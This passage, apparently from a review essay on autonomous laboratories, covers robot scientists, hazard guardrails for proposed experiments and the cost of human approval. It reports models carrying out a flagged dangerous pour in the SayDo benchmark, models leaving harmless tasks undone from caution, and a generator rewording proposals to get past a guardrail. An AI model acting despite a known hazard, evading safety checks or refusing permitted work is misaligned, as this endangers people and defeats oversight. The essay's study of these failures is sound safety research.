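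The robot Eve tests part of a chemical library, then retests the hits at several doses. Finally, it fits a model that predicts a chemical's effect from its structure and uses active learning to choose what to test next. People defined the problem and built the tests, work that Williams and colleagues call "the extent of human intellectual effort". People also maintained the robot, supplied the yeast and started some of the programs by hand.

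Eve made its best-known discovery by screening a library of about 1,600 known drugs, without using the third stage, so it contributed speed rather than clever selection. It found that TNP-470, a compound that researchers had investigated as a cancer drug, inhibits an enzyme in the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax*. In follow-up tests, the parasite's enzyme was about 1,000 times as sensitive to the compound as the human one.

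Eve ran three rounds of active learning, with 96 chemicals in each. But the evidence that this saves money comes from simulations that used the results of a finished screen of 14,400 chemicals. In Williams and colleagues' example, testing between a third and a half of the library was most economical.

In 2020, a team at the University of Liverpool used a mobile robot to do a chemist's work with standard laboratory equipment. The robot drove around the laboratory, testing catalysts that use light to produce hydrogen from water. It ran 688 experiments in eight days and found mixtures about six times as active as the initial ones. Bayesian optimisation chose the mixtures by varying ten quantities that people had selected.

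In a much larger search, described in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to a robot laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The task was cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, nutrients and material extracted from cells. People chose the objective of minimising the cost per gram of a fluorescent test protein. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

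After six rounds in six months, the best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the best previously published mixture. Smith and colleagues report 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates over the six rounds, and 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates in total.

Ginkgo's staff wrote all the laboratory protocols, and explicit code rejected any design the robots could not carry out. The staff also bought some of the ingredients GPT-5 suggested. More than 20 of its suggestions were new to the project, and several ended up in the best mixtures. GPT-5 proposed some of these before it saw the earlier record-holders' paper, which had independently identified the same substances as important.

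It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. The biggest jump came in the first round after GPT-5 received internet access, data-analysis tools, more detailed results and the paper describing the previous record. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that Ginkgo's staff improved the DNA and the cell extract at the same time. The study did not test a standard method, such as Bayesian optimisation, with the same number of plates, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 was better.

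The project was also a small test of using one model to judge another's ideas. In the early rounds, a language model playing the role of a senior scientist scored GPT-5's designs. The best mixtures came from high-scoring and low-scoring designs alike, and costs kept falling in two rounds without scoring.

### From a written request to working equipment

All these laboratories relied on engineers to connect and program their equipment. Coscientist, which chemists built around GPT-4 in 2023, took over part of that work. It searched the internet and technical manuals, and wrote code that made equipment carry out chemical reactions. King notes that it depended heavily on reliable prompts and could damage hardware if a plan failed. According to *Embodied Science* (Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), such systems use results to improve the current task but do not accumulate knowledge over a long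 series of discoveries.

In *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), AI agents running on GPT-6 Astra added new abilities to a laboratory. The agents started with a scientific goal, photographs of the room and information about the devices. They built a simulated copy of the laboratory and identified what the equipment could not yet do. They then developed the missing skills, first in simulation and then by trial and error on real robots.

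One skill was loading a plate of samples into an instrument designed for human hands. The robot had to release a spring-loaded catch, pull out a drawer and place the plate to within a millimetre. In another case, the system detected that a device had no holder for a vial, so it designed one, printed it in plastic and installed it with a robot arm.

Reasoning about every movement was too slow for a chemical experiment, so once a skill worked reliably, the agents turned it into an ordinary script with fixed actions and sensor checks. The script runs without the language model and returns control to it only if something unexpected happens. This is relevant to keeping agency out of a scientific AI, because a laboratory can use an agent to develop a skill without needing one each time the skill runs.

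The main demonstration made quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals that glow under ultraviolet light. The system prepared a plate of 96 samples, moved it between instruments and measured the samples for eight hours. People requested the chemistry, prepared the stock solutions and approved the plan. Because the experiment used a preset grid of 48 combinations of ingredients and acidity, no result influenced which sample came next, so the demonstration tested building and operating a laboratory but not choosing experiments.

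Some of the more ambitious demonstrations, such as robots carrying samples between floors of a building, took place only in simulation. Bai and colleagues have not yet measured whether reusing skills reduces the engineering work needed for each new task.

### Faults that stop a laboratory

Long experiments need very reliable equipment. The quantum-dot experiment used 236 liquid-handling commands. If each command had a 99 percent chance of working, all 236 would work only 9 percent of the time. If each had a 99.9 percent chance, all would work 79 percent of the time. Even a reliable laboratory therefore needs somebody or something to deal with faults.

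At A-Lab, a materials laboratory in Berkeley, California, robots mix powders, bake them and analyse the products through the night, while an AI agent interprets the results and proposes further experiments. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that work stops if a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. The robots cannot always restart themselves, so the system alerts a person, often a graduate student, who can check the cameras and try to fix the problem from bed.

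A-Lab completes experimental cycles about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Sisson. At that rate, an eight-hour stoppage loses as many cycles as one person could complete in 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could press its start button.

Faults that don't stop the laboratory are harder to notice. Some devices in the Toronto laboratory that Bai and colleagues used failed without reporting an error, so the agent could not tell whether an action had worked. Cameras could not show how far a needle should go into a vial, and a person had to help set the depth. When agents disagreed, they sometimes had repetitive exchanges until a person intervened.

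Sparkes and colleagues had described similar limits with Adam. Its software could handle noisy measurements, gaps in the data and some contamination, but people were better at noticing flawed or misplaced plastic plates and faulty instruments.

Robots can also carry out a bad design exactly as written. GPT-5 once made a unit conversion error, and Ginkgo's robots filled a plate with mixtures that contained only glucose and ribose and therefore produced no protein. This was one of only two plates out of 480 with a fundamental design flaw. The rate was low largely because code checked each design. Smith and colleagues asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as they needed because some would fail the check.

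Poor measurements were a more serious problem in the first round. Identical mixtures on the same plate gave results that varied by more than 40 percent. GPT-5 pointed this out in its notes, but Ginkgo's staff reduced the typical variation to 17 percent by testing the solutions by hand, diluting some and changing others so that fewer ingredients would settle out. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the work still needed experienced operators for such practical details.

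### Deciding what a result means

A-Lab is the best-known robot laboratory whose conclusions were disputed. In 2023, its team reported in *Nature* that the lab had autonomously made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later corrected the paper.

Part of the difficulty is that chemists identify a powder by shining X-rays through it and comparing the resulting pattern with the one expected from a known or predicted crystal. Computer predictions usually give each element its own positions in the crystal. In a real sample, two elements can share the same positions, and the product may then be a material that chemists already know. Its pattern can look like the one expected from the predicted crystal, so software that looks for that crystal may report a success. The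 claim of novelty can therefore be wrong even when the robots do everything correctly.

Adam made a similar mistake on a smaller scale. It concluded that a gene codes for glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine, and tests with 11 nutrients were consistent with this. But the gene codes for part of a protein that helps regulate the cell's metabolism, which could also explain the results. Adam's model could not represent that type of regulation, so Adam could not generate this alternative explanation. The gene may do both jobs. As in other cases of misspecification, more experiments of the same kind would not have helped.

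People also took the measurement behind the protein project's headline figure of $422, using small tubes. Robots tested GPT-5's mixtures in plates with 384 tiny wells. The tubes let in more oxygen, and the winning mixture produced about ten times as much protein in them as in the plates. Measuring in tubes was necessary for comparison with the earlier record of $698, which also came from tubes. Another of the best mixtures, tested on twelve other proteins, produced only six in amounts large enough to see with a standard laboratory method.

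King lists the ability to "distinguish a failed theory from a failed experiment" among the goals for future systems. The Chalmers study shows why this is difficult. Extra glutamate did not have the predicted effect on yeast in formic acid, which could have meant the theory was wrong. But glutamate had not clearly built up inside the cells, so the experiment had not fully tested the theory. The researchers could tell these possibilities apart only because the system measured the cells' chemistry as well as their growth.

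### Who did what

The levels in this table are estimates based on King's scale of autonomy. Robin and Co-Scientist, which proposed ideas for people to test, would also be at level 2.

| System | Level | What chose the experiments | What ran them | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coscientist | 2 | GPT-4, for a task that a user requested | Equipment controlled by GPT-4's code | Set each task |
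| Self-Building Labs | 2 | A preset grid, for the quantum dots | Robots, with skills the agents had developed | Set the goal, approved the plan, resolved uncertainties |
| Chalmers yeast study | 2 to 3 | Regression weights; GPT-4o designed the tests | Eve and other robots | Set the scope, reviewed safety, moved some plates and files |
| Adam | 3 | Logic and a model of yeast | Robots | Built the model, supplied materials, checked some conclusions |
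| Eve | 3 | Fixed screening, then active learning | Robots | Built the tests, maintained the robot, confirmed the drug's target |
| Liverpool's mobile robot | 3 | Bayesian optimisation | A mobile robot | Chose the goal and the ten quantities |
| A-Lab | 3 | An AI agent, within a direction set by people | Robots | Set the direction, repaired faults, checked the materials |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | 3 | GPT-5, within limits enforced by code | Robots | Set the goal, wrote protocols, improved materials, tested the winners in tubes |

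Automation helped most clearly with running large numbers of experiments and recording the results. It also helped to choose experiments, but this benefit is harder to measure because few of these projects compared their method with a simpler one under the same conditions. Sparkes and colleagues did not consider their early robots cost-effective compared with human scientists, though they expected this to change.

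### Autonomy within limits

King writes that the instruments, materials, goals and permitted actions of current systems are mostly fixed in advance. This is true of every system in the table, and none of them had to set its own overall goal to get its results. King told Wik (2026, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*) that people are still essential for setting research priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and ensuring ethical oversight.

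Some of the systems set smaller goals for themselves. The Chalmers system selected aminoadipate for testing, GPT-5 proposed new ingredients, and the Toronto agents identified a device's need for a vial holder. A predictor with a suitable scaffold could probably have produced the first two, since both amount to ranking compounds by how likely they are to help. Learning to open a stiff drawer, by contrast, takes repeated attempts and feedback from a real robot, though that goal still came from the experiment that people had requested.

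None of these projects tried to let a machine choose its own research programme, so they provide no evidence about whether science would benefit from such open-ended autonomy. Zhuang and colleagues suggest testing long-term autonomy by whether a system can complete many cycles of hypothesis, experiment and revision over a long period, with little human help, while keeping its work safe, reproducible and traceable. They say that most current demonstrations fall short of this.

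A closed loop can run well and still be unable to assess whether its task is the right one. If people ask it to reduce a cost, more cycles may lower it further, but they won't show that another problem matters more. Zhuang and colleagues similarly criticize laboratories such as A-Lab for responding to a failed experiment by adjusting its settings rather than revising a scientific explanation.

Published cases also make robot laboratories seem to succeed more often than they do, because a team that finds a better catalyst is more likely to publish than one whose robots jam for six months. Reviews can make this worse by selecting notable results. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, for example, lists a 2021 project that improved an enzyme test after trying only 7 percent of the possible combinations. A laboratory buying the same equipment can learn little from that result about how well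 its own projects will go.

The Chalmers group stores both refuted and confirmed hypotheses, and this has already let it skip an experiment. Its system had proposed that proline makes yeast more vulnerable to formic acid, but the database already held a test of that combination that showed no such effect. Other laboratories could use a record like this to avoid repeating failures. To judge how autonomous the laboratories are, they would also need to know how many projects each one started and how often somebody had to step in, since "minimal human intervention" could mean one visit a week or one an hour.

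## Screening proposed experiments for hazards

A laboratory that automatically runs the most informative experiment needs a separate check for danger, because expected information gain (EIG) does not measure harm. Sometimes an experiment is informative because it is dangerous. Suppose two equally likely theories make opposite predictions about whether a mixture will explode at 150°C. Heating a flask of it to that temperature would show which is right, so the experiment has the maximum EIG of 1 bit, but it also has a 50 percent chance of causing an explosion.

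An experiment's score can include a penalty for expected harm, but a large enough gain in information can then outweigh a serious danger. A limit on expected harm avoids this trade-off by excluding any experiment that exceeds it, however informative the experiment would be.

### The guardrail rule

In the 2025 proposal for Scientist AI, the guardrail for experiments is a simple threshold on the probability of harm. In their 2026 safety argument, Bengio and colleagues give a more exact rule, but they define it for releasing the predictor's answers. Applied to experiments, it would be:

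rise in log-odds = log( p₁ / (1 − p₁) ) − log( p₀ / (1 − p₀) )

Here p₁ is the probability of harm if the laboratory runs the experiment, and p₀ is the probability if it does not. The guardrail blocks the experiment if the rise reaches the threshold. If running the experiment would increase the probability of harm from 0.01 to 0.1 percent, the rise is about 2.3.

Subtracting the second term keeps risks that were already there, such as a fire elsewhere in the building, from counting against an experiment. But when probabilities are small, the change in log-odds measures how many times larger the risk becomes, not how large it is. A rise from 10 to 50 percent adds only 2.2 to the log-odds, so a threshold of 2.3 would allow it but block a rise from 0.01 to 0.1 percent. A laboratory would probably want a cap on p₁ as well.

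The rule also assumes that doing nothing is safe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where inaction is risky need separate analysis. Chemistry has many such cases. For example, abandoning a reaction that needs constant cooling can be more dangerous than finishing it. A screen should therefore check the whole procedure, including how to stop it, before the first step.

People also have to define harm, and ordinary language is ambiguous. "No toxic release" might mean no toxic gas outside the fume hood or none at all. Under the 2025 proposal, the guardrail would estimate the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation, which favours the stricter reading.

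### When theories disagree about the danger

A predictor's average over theories can hide a danger that only an unlikely theory predicts. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. The safest policy is to listen to the most worried member, but some members are much less credible than others. Suppose there are three theories about an experiment:

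| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm under the theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 60% |

The average chance of harm is 0.87 percent, so a 1 percent limit would allow the experiment. The 2024 rule ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. It then uses the highest chance of harm among the theories it keeps. If α is 0.05, the rule keeps A and B and returns 2 percent. If α is 0.005, it also keeps C and returns 60 percent. Both results exceed the 1 percent limit, so the rule blocks the experiment in either case.

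The rule comes with a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, its estimate is never below the true chance of harm, at any time or for any action, provided that:

α < δ × prior probability of the true theory

The guarantee holds even if earlier results influence which data are collected next, as when a system chooses its own experiments. But it can make screening too cautious. Under a prior that halves with each bit of a theory's length, a true theory 20 bits long starts with a probability of about one in a million. For 95 percent confidence, α must then be below about one in 20 million. The rule would therefore keep some extremely improbable theories, and a few of those may predict disaster from almost any experiment. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem. The guarantee also requires the true theory to have a nonzero prior probability, so it fails under misspecification.

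The rule was tested in a simulated game with ten levers. Each pull gave a random reward, and a reward above a set level caused an explosion that ended the game. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every pull, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than a guardrail that used the ordinary average. The practical case for the cautious rule is therefore still weak, although this game has few of the rare, neglected dangers the rule is meant to catch.

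Keeping several theories could also protect the instruments that detect harm. Suppose one theory defines harm as a gas leak and another defines it as an alarm from the gas detector. While the detector works, both theories fit the data equally well. If the first theory also counts disabling the detector as harm, a guardrail that keeps both theories can block an experiment that would disable the detector, even if the detector has never been disabled before.

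### Expanding from settings known to be safe

Chemists often deal with an uncertain danger by starting small and gradually increasing the temperature or quantity. Safe Bayesian optimisation algorithms take the same approach. SafeOpt, a 2015 example, starts with at least one setting known to be safe. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes how it then tries only settings that meet the safety limit even under a pessimistic estimate.

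Suppose the pressure in a reactor must not exceed 10 bar, and the chemists know that 50°C is safe. The pessimistic estimate of the pressure at that temperature is 6 bar. If the pressure can rise by at most 0.2 bar per degree, every temperature up to 70°C is also safe. A test at 70°C might then show that the pressure is at most 7.4 bar, which extends the safe range to 83°C.

SafeOpt considers settings within the safe range that might either perform best or extend the range. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) adapts the method to several limits at once, such as pressure and temperature. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) presents a method that extends the safe range first and then searches inside it for the best setting. A scaffold could use the same safe range but rank the settings in it by EIG.

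The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the search never breaks the limit. It depends on how pessimistic the estimates are. The 2018 version sets the safety margin at β standard deviations, where:

β = B + σ √( 2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ)) )

B limits how irregular the true relationship can be, σ describes the measurement noise, and γ reflects how flexible the model is. If B is 2, σ is 0.1, γ is 5 and δ is 0.01, then β is 2.46. If B is really 4, β should be 4.46. People have to supply B, usually without a way to measure it, and the guarantee fails if their value is too low. Some popular versions of SafeOpt also drop the separate limit on how steeply the measurement can change and rely only on the model's estimates.

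Real danger can rise more steeply than the model allows. For example, a mixture may be stable at 80°C and react uncontrollably at 85°C. The method also needs a measurement that gives some warning, as pressure does, and a way to measure how similar two settings are. It suits temperatures, flow rates and doses much better than new molecules, since a small change to a molecule can make it far more toxic.

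### How well models recognise laboratory hazards

For experiments without a known safe starting point, a person or a system must judge the hazard from a description. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested 19 language models on this in *LabSafety Bench*. The best model, GPT-4o, answered 87 percent of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly. But when the models had to list the hazards in realistic laboratory scenarios, none scored above 70 percent. They did worst at spotting improper operations, averaging 53 percent. GPT-4o-mini scored highest at listing hazards, partly because it wrote longer lists, and it fell behind GPT-4o when every model had to name the same number.

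The gap between knowing the rules and applying them also appeared in newer models. In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures from a robot's cameras and asked them to find the hazards and plan a safe response to each of 164 tasks. GPT-5.2 had the highest safety score of the models listed, 53.7 out of 100, while people with relevant training scored 87.3. In the more dangerous scenes, GPT-5.2 underestimated the risk 33 percent of the time, compared with 5.5 percent for people. One cause was that models paid too little attention to transparent glassware, a serious weakness in a chemistry laboratory.

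The most recent test suggests that recognising a hazard is no longer the main difficulty. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on harmless-sounding instructions in scenes with a hidden danger. For example, a robot was told to pour leftovers into a waste beaker, but one leftover was bleach and the beaker held acid. Six of the 11 tasks took place in a laboratory and five in a home. The models chose the dangerous action 14 percent of the time when asked in a chat what a robot should do, but carried it out 47 percent of the time when they controlled a simulated robot arm.

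Three models with downloadable weights accounted for the whole increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2 to 80 percent, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at or below 10 percent. In 73 percent of the unsafe runs, the model had flagged the hazard before it acted. In one of those runs, DeepSeek's model noted that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas and decided to mention this in its report, but still poured the bleach into the acid.

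This is evidence for keeping the guardrail separate from whatever carries out the experiment. A few lines of code that blocked any action the model had flagged as hazardous would have stopped that pour. They would not have helped in the 32 percent of unsafe runs with continuous robot control or simulation in which the model's output never mentioned the hazard.

Caution also interfered with harmless work. GPT-6.1 Sol left 32 percent of the harmless laboratory tasks unfinished and GPT-6 Astra left 41 percent, often because they stopped to ask where to put a harmless liquid. Some of these failures came from the simulated robot rather than the model's caution. But even when Alt changed the dangerous scenes to include a safe way to do the job, the two models declined or asked a question in 84 percent of runs with continuous control. A screen that could suggest a smaller quantity or a different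 waste bottle would allow experiments that a simple refusal would block.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms if dangerous proposals are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 proposed experiments are hazardous, and a screen catches 95 percent of the hazardous ones but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 99.9 | 109.4 |
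| Passed | 0.5 | 9,890.1 | 9,890.6 |

Of about 109 alarms, fewer than 10 are real. Catching every hazardous proposal would barely change this proportion, but reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would make about half of the alarms real. If the screen stopped harmless work as often as GPT-6.1 Sol did, it would raise about 3,200 false alarms. That figure is probably too high for routine work, because Alt's harmless scenes closely resembled dangerous ones.

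The table also assumes that each proposal gets one try. If a system rewords and resubmits a blocked proposal, and each version has an independent 5 percent chance of passing, a hazardous experiment has a 64 percent chance of getting through within 20 tries. King points out that nature is honest, in that it does not try to deceive scientists, but this is not true of an experiment generator whose training rewards it for getting past the guardrail. A scaffold can reduce this risk by counting repeated attempts and by keeping the guardrail's verdicts out of the generator's training.

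### Rules in code and checks on materials

Some automated laboratories rely on fixed rules instead of a general estimate of harm. *Safe-SDL* (2026) explains that they need to write these rules down because traditional laboratory safety assumes a person is present to notice problems and step in. A chemist may never have written "do not heat a sealed flask" in a protocol, but a robot needs that rule in a form it can check.

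*LabGuard* (2026) starts from 203 written safety rules, taken from manuals, chemical hazard statements, reference works and experts. It pairs each rule with a formal condition that software can check while a robot is working. The conditions cover matters such as incompatible materials, quantities, equipment and waste. Five people reviewed every rule and settled disagreements by majority.

Other designs check the plan before it starts. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes one that runs each plan in a simulated copy of the laboratory, which rejects overfilled containers, collisions and hazardous combinations of reagents. In *PUDA* (2026), an AI agent can choose from a list of named commands, but only human-reviewed code moves the hardware, and the agent cannot rewrite that code during an experiment. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026)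 describes a real chemistry laboratory where an agent chose which samples to measure but could not control the instrument directly or change the limits researchers had set.

Fixed rules are easy to audit and always produce the same verdict for the same plan, but they cover only hazards that somebody has anticipated. A table of incompatible chemicals will not contain a compound that nobody has made before, but a system that seeks new knowledge may propose one. A predictor can estimate the risk of such a compound from similar ones, so the two kinds of check work best together.

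Suppliers provide another check, because most experiments need materials from outside the laboratory. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and verify the customer's identity. Chemical suppliers restrict sales of controlled substances. These checks are useful because they do not depend on the laboratory's own software, but not every supplier performs them, and they miss some hazards.

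### Harm that no single experiment shows

An experiment can be safe for everyone in the laboratory but cause harm outside it, by producing waste that pollutes a river or a result that would help somebody make a poison. Alt relates the hidden dangers in *SayDo* to the older problem of negative side effects, in which an agent with a harmless goal damages something the goal does not mention. A guardrail can account for pollution, which a pressure limit cannot, but only if its definition of harm includes pollution and its predictions extend beyond the end of the experiment.

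Small risks also add up. In the game with ten levers, 25 pulls with a 10 percent risk each would cause an explosion 93 percent of the time. If a laboratory set up 1,000 experiments a day, as Adam could, and each had an independent 0.01 percent chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident in ten days would be 63 percent. Keeping that chance below 1 percent would require an average risk of about one in a million per experiment, and nobody can reliably estimate such a small probability for a new reaction.

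In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues therefore set one threshold for each release and another for the whole series. They do not prove that the series will meet its threshold if every release meets its own. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among the releases or tracking how much of it remains, but leave the details to future work.

A budget works for risks that add up, but not for steps that are harmless individually and dangerous together. One experiment might leave acid in a shared waste bottle, and a later one might add bleach. Each would pass a screen that checked only its own ingredients. A series of acceptable studies could also together provide the knowledge to make something harmful. The guardrail formula allows the estimate to take earlier releases into account, but Scientist AI has no memory between queries. The scaffold would have to keep a record of earlier experiments,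 including what is in the waste bottle, and supply it with every new proposal.

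## Human approval and its cost in speed

Automatic screens miss some hazards, so a laboratory may also want a person to approve experiments before its robots run them. How much this slows research depends on how long the experiments take and on what the person approves.

### Throughput and delay

Approval can limit how many experiments a laboratory runs:

throughput = the smaller of the laboratory's rate and the reviewer's rate

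A reviewer who needs ten minutes per experiment can approve 48 in an eight-hour day. A laboratory that can set up 1,000 experiments a day, as Adam could, would need 21 such reviewers to keep its robots busy.

Approval also adds a delay whenever the choice of each experiment depends on the last result:

total time = number of rounds × (experiment time + wait for approval)

Thirty rounds lasting four hours each take five days. If each round also waits 12 hours for approval, perhaps because the reviewer is asleep, the project takes 20 days. Hiring more reviewers shortens this delay only if approvals come sooner.

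The robots don't have to stand idle during the wait for approval. A laboratory with four such projects could run one while the other three wait, and finish all four in about 20 days, which is as long as it would take to run them one after another without approval. The laboratory loses almost no throughput, but it can no longer get a project's answer in five days.

The delay matters much less when the experiments themselves are slow:

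| Length of one experiment | 30 rounds without approval | 30 rounds with 12-hour waits | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 3 hours | 15 days | 121 times |
| 4 hours | 5 days | 20 days | 4 times |
| 4 days | 120 days | 135 days | 1.13 times |
| 60 days | 1,800 days | 1,815 days | 1.01 times |

Adam's yeast experiments usually took four days, so approval would have slowed them only slightly. Much of biomedicine is also at the slow end of the table. Fang and colleagues imagine research in which AI continuously reviews hypotheses as results come in, while scientists choose which experiments to pursue. If a test takes weeks, a day spent choosing it adds little delay.

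### What batches give up

Approving experiments in batches means fewer waits, but no experiment can make use of the results of others in its batch. Suppose chemists want to know the temperature at which a reaction starts, and it could lie in any of 64 narrow intervals. Each test takes four hours and shows whether the reaction starts above or below one temperature. If the tests in a batch run side by side, the choices are:

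| Tests per batch | Batches | Total tests | Time without approval | Time with 12-hour waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 24 hours | 96 hours |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 12 hours | 48 hours |
| 7 | 2 | 14 | 8 hours | 32 hours |
| 63 | 1 | 63 | 4 hours | 16 hours |

Batches of three halve the time but use 50 percent more tests. That is worthwhile if tests are cheap, but not if each one uses up a rare material.

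Human approval adds little delay when a laboratory works in large batches and a person approves each batch as a whole. GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots tested nearly 30,000 protein-making mixtures in six rounds over six months. Approving each mixture separately, at ten minutes each, would have taken one person more than two years of full-time work. Approving each round as a whole, with a 12-hour wait per round, would have added three days.

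### Forms of approval

A person can also approve something broader than a list of experiments. The times in this table are for 30 experiments of four hours each, with a 12-hour wait whenever a person has to decide. They assume that each batch contains five experiments run side by side, that one experiment in 20 is in the high-risk tier, and that the machine flags one in 100 as an exception.

| What a person approves | What the machine does without a person | Average time |
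|---|---|---|
| Each experiment | Proposes experiments and runs the approved ones | 20 days |
| Each batch | The same, but five at a time | 4 days |
| A range of conditions, in advance | Also chooses experiments within the range | 5.5 days |
| Experiments in the high-risk tier | Also chooses and runs the low-risk ones, and often assigns the tiers | 5.8 days |
| Exceptions only | Also decides when to ask a person | 5.2 days |

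An approved range of experiments might be "any of these 96 solvents, below 60°C". University biosafety and ethics committees mostly work similarly, approving a protocol under which researchers then run many experiments. They often meet about once a month. At that rate, approving each of 30 rounds separately would add about two and a half years of waiting.

Tiers and exceptions are nearly as fast as no approval, but they only work if the machine correctly flags the cases that need a person. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) suggests involving an expert only when the model is very uncertain, or when several candidates look equally good. This saves the expert's time, but a model can be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is low. The straight line fitted to a curve had almost no uncertainty in its prediction for the centre, so it would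 never have triggered a request for help. A laboratory can partly make up for this by having someone check a random sample of the experiments that the machine didn't flag. If one in 100 of those experiments should have been flagged, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one that was missed.

In recent laboratories, people mostly approve plans or directions. In the quantum-dot experiment by Bai and colleagues, one approval covered the whole run. The system recorded a digital fingerprint of the reviewed protocol file, and the equipment's control software would reject the file if it changed. This prevents the system from running a plan other than the approved one, but it also rules out adapting the plan partway through. Operators could stop the experiment at any time, and trial and error with real robots also needed a user's approval. Sisson reports that people at A-Lab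 set the direction of research and decide what to test next.

### What expert reviewers contribute

Most of the evidence on human input comes from Bayesian optimisation and concerns whether experts improve the search, not whether they prevent accidents. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025) describes a comparison in which 50 expert chemists and an optimiser all tried to raise the yield of the same reaction by adjusting its conditions. The chemists' yields were 15 percent higher in the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the optimiser was ahead on average.

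Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023), in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, found the same early advantage when engineers and algorithms competed in a virtual game about making computer chips. The algorithms were more efficient later, according to *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026). So if the aim is only to find good candidates quickly, an expert's time is best used at the start. Some laboratories therefore let people guide the early experiments and then switch to full autonomy. *Human-AI Collaborative Autonomous Experimentation With Proxy Modeling for Comparative Observation* (2026) criticises this arrangement because it assumes that the novel experiments will come early.

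Experts can also contribute without making the laboratory wait. Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2024), in *How Useful is Intermittent, Asynchronous Expert Feedback for Bayesian Optimization?*, had simulated experts compare pairs of past candidates at random moments while the search continued. A second model learned the experts' preferences, and the search picked the candidate with the highest value of:

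score = predicted result + γ × predicted preference

The parameter γ sets how much weight the expert's opinion gets. With the usual type of model, expert feedback significantly improved the search on all four standard test problems, even when it arrived in only a tenth of the rounds. Feedback made the search worse on one of these problems when the model was a neural network, apparently because γ stayed constant throughout.

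*Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) gives expert advice less weight as results accumulate, so even deliberately bad advice does no lasting harm to the search. This is sensible for advice about where the best candidate is, but a veto on dangerous experiments should not weaken over time. Feedback that never blocks an experiment can't replace approval either, because it may arrive after an accident has happened.

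Reviewers also notice what the score leaves out, though this contribution is harder to measure. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* lists safety, regulation, and whether a process would work at factory scale among the things that are hard to encode. Noticing such problems requires attention, which declines as a reviewer reads one harmless proposal after another. If one proposal in 1,000 is hazardous, a reviewer who handles 48 a day will see one about every 21 working days. A reviewer who would catch 90 percent of hazards by reading carefully, but reads only one proposal in five that way and approves the rest, will catch 18 percent.

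A ranked list of experiments with precise-looking scores encourages automation bias, which is excessive trust in a machine's recommendations. Laboratories could measure this bias by occasionally adding a proposal they know is hazardous and would never run, then checking whether the reviewer rejects it.

### Whether AI could do the reviewing

An AI reviewer that answered in one minute would add only half an hour to the 30-round project. The value of its approval would depend on what it is supposed to judge.

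*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge the merit of research proposals. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, first alone and then after discussing them in pairs. The proposals were about AI safety, so the results may not carry over to chemistry or biology.

The researchers often disagreed about which of two proposals was better. Before discussion, one researcher's preference matched another's 53 percent of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion, the overall rate was 49 percent. It reached 68 percent when the first researcher felt strongly confident, but that was the case in fewer than a fifth of comparisons. When people judge merit in this way, one person's approval may depend as much on who reviewed the proposal as on the proposal itself.

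For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77 percent of these choices. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60 percent, and no other model clearly beat chance. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed some models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this.

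Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers and the models, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models wrote little and could not search the web.

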